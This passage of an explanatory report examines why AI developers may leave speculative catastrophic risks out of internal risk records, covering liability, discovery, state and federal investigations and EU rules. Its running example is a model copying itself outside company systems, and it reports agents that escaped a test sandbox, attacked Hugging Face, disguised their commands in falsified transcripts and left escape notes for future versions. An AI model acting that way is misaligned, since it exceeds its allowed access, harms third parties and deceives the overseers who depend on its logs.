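# Incentives against recording speculative catastrophic risks in companies' AI risk records

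## What an AI risk record contains and why a speculative entry is a problem

An AI risk record is any internal document in which a company lists what could go wrong with an AI system, how bad it would be and what the company is doing about it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, benefit from such records for much the same reasons as aircraft makers and hospitals. Staff leave or forget, and an unrecorded danger tends to have nobody working on it. Some of the dangers that worry these developers are catastrophes that have never happened and whose probability nobody can estimate. An engineer who records one may help to prevent it, but the company has a reason to prefer that it be left out, because a plaintiff, regulator, reporter or shareholder may use the entry years later to show that the company knew about the danger.

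### Hazard logs and risk registers

A hazard log is a record from safety engineering that covers one system, such as a radar or a train, throughout its working life. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for military projects, describes the log as a continually updated record of a system's hazards, the accidents they could lead to and the sequences of events in between. Under this procedure, project staff enter conceivable hazards, including ones that nobody has yet experienced.

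A risk register comes from general management and covers anything that could disrupt an organisation's plans, such as a lawsuit, a currency swing or a cyberattack. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US government's standards institute, uses a broad international definition of a register as a record of information about identified risks. Severity in a hazard log means deaths, injuries and damage, including harm to the public, whereas impact in a register usually means harm to the organisation's own mission, finances and reputation. An event that kills people outside the organisation may therefore appear in a register mainly as a legal and reputational loss.

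Both have much the same fields: the hazard, its cause, how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, who owns the problem, what action they are taking, and whether the entry is open or closed. A hazard log from the NHS, Britain's public health service, also lists ratings for each hazard before and after the proposed safeguards, and an owner for any remaining risk. Contractors following *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, must also record how they verified that a safeguard reduced the risk, and any formal decision to accept the risk that remains.

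Risk registers often have no column for evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for cross-references to the supporting analysis. NIST suggests a separate "risk detail record", which may hold the assumptions, the names of the people involved and the date someone first documented the risk. Keeping this material separate is good practice for an ordinary hazard. But when the evidence is a single odd observation, it is nearly the whole entry, and a reader needs to see it next to the severity rating.

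### An entry with a blank where the number should be

A catastrophic risk is one that could cause mass casualties or comparably severe harm. It is speculative if its mechanism is plausible but nobody can yet estimate its probability from data.

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, drawing on earlier analyses, warn that developers may run their most advanced models inside the company for long periods, with wider permissions than a customer's version would have, and that such a model might establish itself on computers the company does not control. Suppose a developer's safety team writes this:

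| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A model used for internal research copies itself outside the company's systems |
| Cause | The model has broad permissions, including access to outside networks |
| Severity | Extreme; mass casualties possible if nobody can find or stop the copy |
| Likelihood | Not estimable |
| Evidence | One ambiguous test result |
| Owner | Head of internal deployment |
| Action | None agreed |
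| Status | Open |

The only evidence anyone has is from the test, in which the model tried to send its own files to an outside server. The testers could not tell whether it was following a badly worded instruction.

The severity field is too coarse. The top category in the US Department of Defense standard begins at one death or a $10 million loss, so it covers both a fatal forklift accident and a mass-casualty event. The likelihood field is worse, because its six levels, from "frequent" to "eliminated", don't include "unknown". Staff who have no data must pick the verbal description that seems to fit, and their choice determines the rating. A catastrophic hazard rates "high" if they choose "occasional", "serious" if they choose "remote", and "medium" if they choose "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Three engineers who know equally little could therefore give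 the self-copying entry three different ratings.

A register has the same problem, because managers rank risks by exposure, which NIST defines as the product of likelihood and impact. If the harm were a million deaths, the expected toll would be a hundredth of a death at a probability of one in a hundred million, and 10,000 deaths at one in a hundred. An honest estimate for the self-copying entry might well span both probabilities, which is too wide a range for managers to rank the risk. If the likelihood is left blank, the entry has no exposure figure and can't be ranked either.

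Makers of medical devices have faced this problem for longer. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/TR 24971* (2020), the Indian edition of an international guide, gives an example where the risk can be calculated. The insulation on a wire cracks with probability 0.01. Three further events, each with probability 0.1, must follow before a user is exposed to the live wire, so the chance of exposure is one in 100,000. One in a thousand exposures is fatal, so the chance of a death is one in a hundred million. If an engineer can estimate only the chance of exposure or only the chance that exposure causes harm, the guide allows the cautious assumption that the other probability is 1. For the self-copying entry both are unknown, so the method gives an uninformative overall probability of 1.

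When nobody can estimate a risk's probability, the guide advises manufacturers to judge the risk on severity alone. Its examples include software failure, sabotage and new hazards that science understands poorly, such as the infectivity of the agent behind mad cow disease. So "not estimable" is an acceptable entry in at least one heavily regulated industry. But judging on severity alone puts the self-copying entry at the top of the list, where the guide calls for controls that prevent the dangerous situation entirely or stop it from leading to harm. "Action: none agreed" looks very bad there. The method may also work poorly for frontier AI, because an imaginative safety team can think of many catastrophes, and severity alone would put all of them at the top together.

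A speculative entry is also hard to close. UK Ministry of Defence practice is to keep a hazard open until staff confirm that every mitigation is complete. Staff should never delete an entry, though they may close it as "out of scope" or "not considered credible" if they give a justification. Our safety team cannot confirm a mitigation because it has not agreed on any. It could close the entry as not credible, but the ambiguous test result is a reason to hesitate. A senior manager could formally accept the risk, but the signed acceptance would show that the manager acknowledged a possible mass-casualty event and proceeded anyway. Most likely, the dated entry stays open.

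The Ministry warns its staff that the log may turn up in legal proceedings, and advises them to keep it accurate, attributable, up to date and complete. A company's lawyer might respond to the same warning by advising staff to write less.

### How the record relates to what developers publish

Under the American military standard, the government has access to the contractor's hazard-tracking system. No outsider automatically has such access to a frontier developer's internal record, unless a statute grants it. Outsiders normally see only published documents. A safety framework is the developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests, the results and the safeguards. A risk report assesses more broadly how dangerous the developer's models are and how well its safeguards work.

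Published documents such as system cards draw on the internal records, but company staff decide what to include. A system card might give the self-copying test a paragraph, or a phrase such as "results were inconclusive", or nothing. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) identifies this as a weakness built into all such documentation, because the developer has to do most of the documenting and can therefore choose which consequences to document. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it. The paper proposes that developers give the authorities their unredacted risk documentation and the public a redacted version.

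A company with a detailed internal record may therefore still publish a brief system card. Even a detailed system card does not prove that the internal record is complete, because a risk that nobody wrote down internally will not appear in the card either.

### Who gains from the entry and who pays for it

Safety engineers can use the entry to decide what to test next. The public benefits because someone may then prevent the catastrophe. The company benefits too, since the catastrophe would almost certainly harm it, but its share of the benefit is small. Suppose the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and the company is worth $500 billion. Bankruptcy caps the shareholders' loss at a twentieth of the damage, so a precaution worth $20 to the world is worth at most $1 to them. Kierans and colleagues describe the same gap in nuclear power, where US law caps liability for an accident at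 the insurance available to the industry, even if the harm is greater.

Against that small share the company sets four costs:

- Liability: an injured person's lawyer can use the entry to argue that the company foresaw the harm.
- Publicity: a reporter who obtains the entry can print "mass casualties possible" without the ambiguous test result beside it.
- Regulatory follow-up: an official who reads the entry can ask what the company did next, and "none agreed" is a poor answer.
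- Securities disclosure: investors can complain that the company described a risk to them as hypothetical while its own staff had evidence of it on file.

Publicity and regulatory questions can arrive even if the model never copies itself anywhere.

Casper and colleagues conclude that developers in safety-critical fields have a "perverse incentive" to suppress documentation when no rule requires it and nobody outside examines it. They quote advice from FindLaw, a legal information site, which warns companies about engineers who notice a possible liability in a design and email a supervisor about it. Metcalf and colleagues make a similar argument, citing tobacco companies, which concealed health risks they knew about, and Facebook's internal research on Instagram and young users. These examples show that the incentive exists and that firms in other industries have acted on it, but they are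 not evidence that any frontier developer has left a particular risk out of its register. Such omissions, by their nature, leave little evidence.

Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that firms often remain legally responsible for harm they claim not to have known about, especially under strict liability, where the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. They rely partly on research into nuclear operators by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that good governance records can reduce exposure and make insurance easier to get. This is a serious objection to the view that anything a company writes down puts it at risk. But those records show companies finding problems and dealing with them, while the self-copying entry describes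 a problem the company has not yet dealt with. Whether the argument carries over depends on what the company writes and does next, which is harder to work out when nobody knows what would fix the problem. Kierans and colleagues also warn against ignoring problems, citing Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which encouraged what two researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued as normal.

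### How a negligence suit runs

Negligence is the ordinary US legal claim that someone's carelessness caused an injury. The injured person (the plaintiff) files a complaint against the company (the defendant). A judge can dismiss the case before it goes further if the complaint's allegations, even if true, would not amount to a legal claim. Otherwise the case enters discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The judge may then decide the case without a trial if the parties have no real dispute about the facts. If they do, the case goes to trial, usually before a jury. Most suits settle before the end of this process, often after each side has seen the other's evidence in discovery.

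To win, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused a real injury. Breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and following industry custom is not always enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Fifteen years later the same judge, Learned Hand, expressed the comparison as a formula in which a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. To apply that formula to a speculative risk, a jury would have to estimate the likelihood that the company's risk record left blank.

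The self-copying entry would bear mainly on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. It could also support punitive damages, which a jury awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The entry alone does not give anybody a case because, as Metcalf and colleagues explain, a plaintiff in federal court must show an injury that is concrete and either actual or imminent. They add that judges screen expert witnesses by asking whether others have tested and reviewed a method, what its error rate is and whether the field accepts it. Much of the science of AI risk might not pass, so an entry in plain English by the company's own staff may be the easiest evidence for a jury to follow. The jurors will also read it knowing that the harm has happened.

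## Who can obtain the record, and by what route

Someone outside the company has to obtain an entry in its AI risk record before a jury can read it. A private plaintiff does this through discovery. Officials can use their own powers to demand documents, often without suing anyone, and an employee can give the record to a reporter.

### Discovery in a private suit

A plaintiff whose suit has reached discovery can request documents from the company in writing. In federal court, the company must hand over documents that are relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case, and not privileged (privilege mainly covers confidential communications with lawyers). State courts have broadly similar rules.

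Relevance is a low standard, and a document can meet it even if it could not be shown to a jury. If a model escaped and shut down a hospital's computers, the self-copying entry would clearly be relevant to the hospital's suit. In a suit over a chatbot's advice to a teenager, the company could object that the entry is irrelevant. The objection would probably succeed unless the plaintiff could show that the same managers had handled both kinds of warning.

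Proportionality limits the cost of producing documents. The judge considers how much is at stake, which side has the information, what each side can afford, and whether the documents would be useful enough to justify the work of finding them. A company might use this to resist a demand for every log of every test it has run, but it would struggle to withhold a risk register on the same grounds, because the register is short, easy to find and available only from the company.

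A party that relies on some of its records in court can also be made to produce related ones. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, music publishers planned to present evidence from their own tests of Anthropic's model, Claude. In the sponsored article *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'*, litigators Cox and Dabdoub (2026) report that the court made the publishers produce all the prompts and outputs their investigators and witnesses had used, including the failed attempts. A developer that defends itself with its successful safety tests could face the same argument and have to produce the ambiguous ones. Cox and Dabdoub also advise companies to assume that most staff conversations with AI tools are discoverable business records. An engineer who asks a chatbot to help word a risk entry may therefore create a discoverable copy of it.

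### Keeping and deleting documents

A company can usually delete old files on a routine schedule, unless a statute requires it to keep them. Once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one, it must preserve any documents that might be relevant, even if the schedule would otherwise delete them.

The federal penalties for losing electronic documents depend on why the company lost them. If it failed to take reasonable care and the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order only what is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the plaintiff tell the jury about the missing files. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the documents, the judge can instruct the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it. In Epic Games' suit against Google, the judge told jurors they could infer that missing staff chats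 were unfavourable to Google, because Google had let them be deleted automatically.

These penalties apply only to documents that once existed. Discovery rules do not require a company to write down a risk in the first place, so a manager worried about disclosure has a reason to stop an entry before it is written.

### Protective orders and the publishers' brief

The public does not automatically see what the parties exchange in discovery. A judge usually issues a protective order, which limits who may read confidential material and forbids its use outside the case. A document is harder to keep confidential once a party files it in support of a motion, because US courts presume that the public may see the material on which judges base their decisions. The company must then give specific reasons for sealing the document, and a newspaper can ask the judge to release it. Embarrassment is rarely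 a good enough reason, but a security weakness may be, so a company could make a fair case for sealing at least the part of an entry that explains how a model might escape.

Court filings can make quotations from internal documents public while the documents themselves stay sealed. On 4 September 2026, in a copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, a group of publishers filed an 84-page brief full of quotations from the two companies' internal communications. Mother Jones, a magazine that is one of the plaintiffs, published a selection. Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, had written of perhaps "the largest theft of labor in human history". When a colleague told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a way around the *New York Times* paywall, Brockman replied "ah nice". Only the lawyers may read the originals, so the public has the phrases that one side chose, without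 the surrounding messages. The plaintiffs have asked the judge to release the originals.

Several of the most damaging lines came from people who were warning their own employer. Hecht also wrote that AI companies had started a "doom loop" that would ruin the publishers they depended on. Glen Weyl, who founded a Microsoft research unit, argued that paying creators was in the company's interest. The publishers also quoted Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI at the end of 2020, more than five years after he made the remark. An engineer who records a catastrophic risk is in a similar position to Hecht, because plaintiffs want to quote warnings that the company ignored. The comparison is limited, though, because Hecht was describing something Microsoft and OpenAI had chosen to do, whereas the self-copying entry describes something that might never happen.

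### State attorneys general after the Hugging Face break-in

A state attorney general enforces consumer-protection law and can usually demand documents before suing, through a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, which works similarly. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. The company can ask a court to narrow the demand, and the attorney general generally must go to court to punish a refusal.

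State officials turned to these powers after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter from 15 attorneys general. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. They also warned of sanctions if OpenAI lost such material and litigation followed. The letter would make it hard for the company to claim that it had no reason to expect a suit, but it did not require OpenAI to hand anything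 over.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office went further on 20 August. Its *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen requests, at least two of which could cover the self-copying entry if it were in OpenAI's files. One is for all material on the safety of model evaluations, including concerns that policies or oversight were lacking, and the other is for every document about any concern staff had raised over the safety of model testing. OpenAI could withhold privileged documents, but would have to list each one with its date, author and subject.

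Alabama also asked for every version of each document. If the safety team had first written "mass casualties possible" and a manager had softened it to "serious harm possible", OpenAI would have to produce both versions. It would also have to identify who destroyed any document that no longer exists, and when, how and why.

Another request is for the names of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a safety or security concern about any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that this request has no date limit, and connects it to the August letter, in which the states told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. Together, the request and the letter may protect people who have already spoken up. But an engineer deciding whether to write an entry now knows that it could put their name on a list for a state investigator, which gives them a personal reason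 not to write it, in addition to the company's reasons.

OpenAI had until 14 September to reply to the subpoena, and its reply had to include a sworn statement that it had not concealed or altered anything. The Next Web notes two possible weaknesses: the subpoena states no penalty, and none of its requests mentions consumers in Alabama.

The public can read Alabama's demand to OpenAI because the Attorney General's Office published it with its 2026 press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI's replies do not become public in the same way, but Ashley Taylor, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, predicts in the firm's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) that Alabama will share them with other states.

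A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to regularly send the state's emergency-services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This comes closer to disclosing the self-copying entry than any subpoena does. But the company writes the summary, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request.

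### The states' lawsuits

Some states have gone on to sue, which also lets them obtain documents through discovery. Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, reports that Florida became the first to do so in June, claiming that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, "ignored warnings" that their product could harm users. To prove that claim, Florida will want any records of those warnings. That month, 42 attorneys general also subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on topics including its treatment of minors and its models' tendency to flatter users.

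Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Six of them had signed the August letter. Each state filed in its own courts, so OpenAI may face eight sets of document requests under eight sets of rules. The states allege that OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, according to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Report. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving its safeguards.

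The states can argue on two grounds that records of speculative risks are relevant. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the complaints cite AI cybersecurity incidents. The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Without these grounds, the states would normally be unable to obtain an entry about a self-copying model, because most of the allegations are about chatbot conversations.

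### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can issue civil investigative demands for documents, written answers and testimony. A company can petition the agency to withdraw or narrow a demand, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce one. Material obtained this way is exempt from public-records requests, but the agency can share it with Congress and, on condition of confidentiality, with state investigators. The public may see some of it if the FTC later sues.

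The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have used unfair or deceptive practices. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the inquiry, reports that the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the launch to "this summer". An early-summer start would fit both accounts. If that timing is right, a developer cannot assume that regulators will seek its safety records only after a visible failure.

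The FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, covering safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. CBS News adds that the agency plans to subpoena third parties later. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as one likely target. If a developer shares its risk record with an outside evaluator, investigators can therefore demand a copy from the evaluator, which may have less money to contest the demand.

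### Congress and the outside investigators

Any member of Congress can ask a company for documents, but the company has no legal duty to reply. A committee can issue a subpoena, and a company that defies it risks contempt proceedings. Committees decide for themselves whether to respect attorney-client privilege, and they can publish what they receive.

After the break-in, OpenAI let three researchers from nonprofits, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine its agents' behaviour. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they worked on site for six days without pay, mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had disguised the commands they ran. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false records of this kind. Even a company's full logs may therefore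 include false records. The researchers did not review OpenAI's own investigation or establish when the company learned what its agents were doing.

Representative Greg Casar (2026) had asked OpenAI for the logs. In his follow-up letter of 2 September, he complained that the company had instead pointed him to its public statements and the researchers' work. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which OpenAI provided some of the logs a week late. Casar also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its safety framework before the test, when it had done so, and who had made the decision. This information is part of an AI risk record, and he was still waiting for an answer.

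Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation a week later. He sent 16 questions, requested a wide range of documents on internal policies, and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its own report (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed account (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, Business Standard, 2026).

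In August the attorneys general complained that OpenAI had not noticed its agents' escape, although they also argued that earlier red flags should have put it on notice. By September, Hawley's complaint was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The evidence that had come out in between included alerts from OpenAI's security systems about suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, which Casar's letter describes. An automated alert does not prove that a manager understood the danger, but the records of these alerts helped change the accusation from carelessness to recklessness.

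### Regulators and courts in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its required safety documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. It has been able to enforce these requests since August 2026. The maximum fine for incomplete or misleading answers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public would not normally see the reply. These duties apply to models on the EU market, and it is less clear how much the Commission could ask about a model that a developer uses only internally.

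Private claimants in many EU countries have no general right to the other side's documents. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives them a limited right. It treats software as a product and lets individuals claim for death, injury, property damage or lost personal data without proving carelessness. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

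If an AI system injures someone, the claimant must present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court then orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order covers only what is necessary and proportionate, and it protects trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Causation is a separate question, but the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

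A further presumption applies to cases that remain excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex. A claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can then have the court presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive is in one respect harsher than the American rules. A failure to disclose is enough for a presumption of defect in the EU, whereas an American judge must find intent before telling a jury to presume that lost electronic files were unfavourable. Because of the directive's presumption for difficult cases, thin records will not always protect a company, which may struggle to rebut the presumption without good documentation of its own.

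These rules have not yet taken effect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put them into national law, and the rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* still described them as due in December. A model kept inside a developer's American offices would probably fall outside the rules, even if it escaped and hurt someone in Europe.

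### Insiders and leaks

An employee can disclose an entry without being asked. The law gives most protection to staff who go to the authorities. California's frontier AI law bars a developer from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. An engineer whose evidence is one ambiguous test result may not be sure of meeting that standard. The California law does not protect employees who tell a reporter, and they may also breach a confidentiality agreement by doing so.

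Some employees still talk to reporters. *Time* quoted an OpenAI staffer who said that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) began a list of questions to Altman on 9 September with that remark. He asked for a description of every such incident and for any recommendations from the board's safety committee that OpenAI had rejected or not carried out.

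On 24 July, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. The attorneys general quoted this account in their preservation letter ten days later. On 20 August, Alabama used the same words in its subpoena to demand all material on any such notes and on OpenAI's response to them.

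## How much a written entry adds to a company's liability

Suppose the model in the self-copying entry does copy itself outside the company, and the copy shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues and obtains the entry in discovery. It could have sued without the entry and might have won, so the entry affects the company's liability only by how much it changes the chance of losing and the size of the award.

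### What the company knew and what it should have known

The hospital can prove foreseeability without showing that anyone at the company foresaw the harm. It only has to show that the company should have known of the danger, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, as opposed to actual knowledge. Usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events.

A written entry is direct proof that the company had actual knowledge that the danger was at least possible. It is also good evidence of constructive knowledge, because the company will struggle to argue that no reasonable developer would have thought of a danger its own engineer wrote down.

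It is unclear whether the hospital would need the entry to establish liability. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a hypothetical case much like this one, in which a model writes a computer worm during testing and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. They think existing law could plausibly make the developer liable. But they also call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", because judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable when liability for it seems unfair. A judge would find that harder with the entry in evidence.

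A company can't protect itself from liability by staying ignorant of published research. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 case about an insulation worker exposed to asbestos, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They must test their products and keep up with scientific discoveries about them, and the law presumes that they know the published findings. If other laboratories had published evidence that models try to copy themselves, a court could still find that a developer with an empty risk register should have foreseen the risk.

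This duty comes from product law, which may not cover a model that the developer never sold. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts most often declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. But ordinary negligence law can lead to a similar result, because the jury compares the developer with a competent one. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk, carry some legal weight for this reason. If competent developers keep risk records, a missing record is some evidence of carelessness.

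But the one ambiguous test result will not appear in published research. An entry therefore adds more to the hospital's case when the danger is specific to the company's own system than when the field has been discussing it for years.

### Warnings and causes

A plaintiff can also claim that the company failed to warn people about a danger it knew or should have known about. This duty can require much more than a warning label. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court described a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking a drug off the market.

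A warning would have done little to help the hospital, which had no dealings with the company and could not have defended itself against a model it had never heard of. The hospital's lawyers would argue instead that the company should have cut off the model's access to outside networks until someone understood the test result. The entry supports this argument because its "cause" field lists that access.

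The same field helps the hospital prove causation, which requires showing that the company's carelessness, and not merely its model, caused the damage. If the model escaped through the network access that the engineer had listed, the connection is fairly clear. Ramakrishnan adds that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so an entry that mainly proves carelessness may also make causation easier to prove.

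### Conscious disregard

Actual knowledge matters most for punitive damages. The usual modern test is whether the defendant consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk, so it isn't enough that the defendant should have known about the risk. California also requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it.

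It therefore matters who saw the entry. A junior engineer's note that no manager opened would support a claim for punitive damages only weakly. The self-copying entry is worse for the company because it names the head of internal deployment as its owner, and a senior manager's signature accepting the risk would be worse still.

The company's best defense is that it knew only that the harm was possible, not that the risk was substantial. A likelihood rating of "not estimable" supports this defense, since engineers can imagine many disasters that will never happen. But the severity field mentions mass casualties, and jurors may consider even a small chance of that substantial. They may also be more forgiving of a company that looked for a solution and failed to find one than of a company whose entry reads "none agreed".

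A developer might instead say that nobody could have predicted or prevented what the model did. Ramakrishnan thinks this would backfire, because a company that released a dangerous model while unable to reduce the danger would risk punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence against a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that the model had passed thorough testing. A company needs records to prove that, and those records may also show which dangers its staff knew about.

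Plaintiffs already allege that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, most of a group of suits over ChatGPT claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs, in its own suit, accuses the company of pressing ahead "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". These are allegations, not findings. Proof of carelessness would be enough to win compensation, but proof of knowledge can also bring punitive damages. Ramakrishnan expects it to raise awards for pain and suffering too, because juries tend to award more when the conduct looks worse.

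### Reading the entry after the harm

Jurors read the entry after the accident, when it looks like a prediction. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgments. One group decided, as if at a public hearing, whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Another group saw matching evidence, presented as a trial after the flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution.

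In the hearing group, 24% thought the precaution was justified, while 57% of the trial group found the city negligent for not taking it. People who knew about the flood also thought it had been more likely. A third group received instructions meant to counteract hindsight, but its verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary trial group.

A company that reasonably decides to do nothing may therefore still be found liable if the harm occurs. The experiment produced this effect without a secret memo, and it did not measure how much such a memo would add to liability. The participants also didn't deliberate as a jury would, and a flood, unlike a speculative AI catastrophe, is a familiar event with a history that people can consult.

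Hindsight bias could well be stronger for a speculative risk. The engineer left the probability blank, so jurors must estimate it themselves to apply Learned Hand's formula, and their most vivid evidence is that the harm occurred.

### Whether liability encourages companies to learn

The discussion so far assumes that the company already knows about the danger. But managers who expect a lawsuit may also decide whether to test for it at all.

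*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses the decision whether to investigate a risk under different liability rules. Invented figures illustrate Shavell's reasoning. A test costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a fault, which the company could repair for $5 million. If left unrepaired, the fault would cause an expected $30 million of harm. Testing and any repair cost $1.5 million on average and prevent an average of $3 million in harm, so testing is worthwhile for society.

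Under strict liability the company would pay for that harm itself, so it compares the same $1.5 million and $3 million, and it tests.

Under a negligence rule, the result depends on what the court expects the company to know. If the court asks what the company should have found out, skipping a worthwhile test is careless and the company would have to pay for the harm, so again it tests. If the court considers only what the company actually knew, a company that skips the test has done nothing wrong and pays nothing. Testing would cost it $1.5 million and gain it nothing, so it doesn't test.

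In negligence cases, American courts are formally supposed to judge a company by what it should have known, which ought to encourage testing. For a speculative risk, though, there may be no agreed test, and the company's experts can plausibly say that nobody knew what to look for. In practice, the court may then judge the company mostly by what it did know, which rewards it for staying ignorant of the risk.

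Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can gather information about how dangerous their products are and may or may not be legally required to disclose it. In the model, mandatory disclosure is better if firms already have the information, because consumers can use it. But firms gather more information if they are free to keep bad news to themselves, and this can make voluntary disclosure better for society overall. The same result holds under negligence. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules are equivalent because information about the risk no longer matters to consumers.

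Legal discovery works somewhat like delayed mandatory disclosure, so the model suggests that it discourages developers from investigating risks. The main benefit of disclosure in the model is that consumers who read a warning can avoid the product. Discovery lacks this benefit because the hospital reads the entry only after its computers have failed. Developers can also learn about a risk and not write it down.

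Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage investigation more in AI than in most dangerous industries. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face regulators who can require tests and reports, which offsets some of the incentive to stay ignorant. He thinks frontier developers face too little of this pressure. He also doubts that strict liability would solve the problem, partly because evidence that a developer knew of a risk would still expose it to punitive damages.

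### What silence saves

An invented example shows how these incentives combine. A company faces a risk with a 0.001 chance of causing harm in a given year, and the damages would be $2 billion. The company can do nothing, write an entry without taking a precaution, or write an entry and take a precaution that halves the chance of harm.

| Choice | Yearly chance of harm | Chance a jury finds the company liable | Average payment if liable | Expected yearly liability |
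|---|---|---|---|---|
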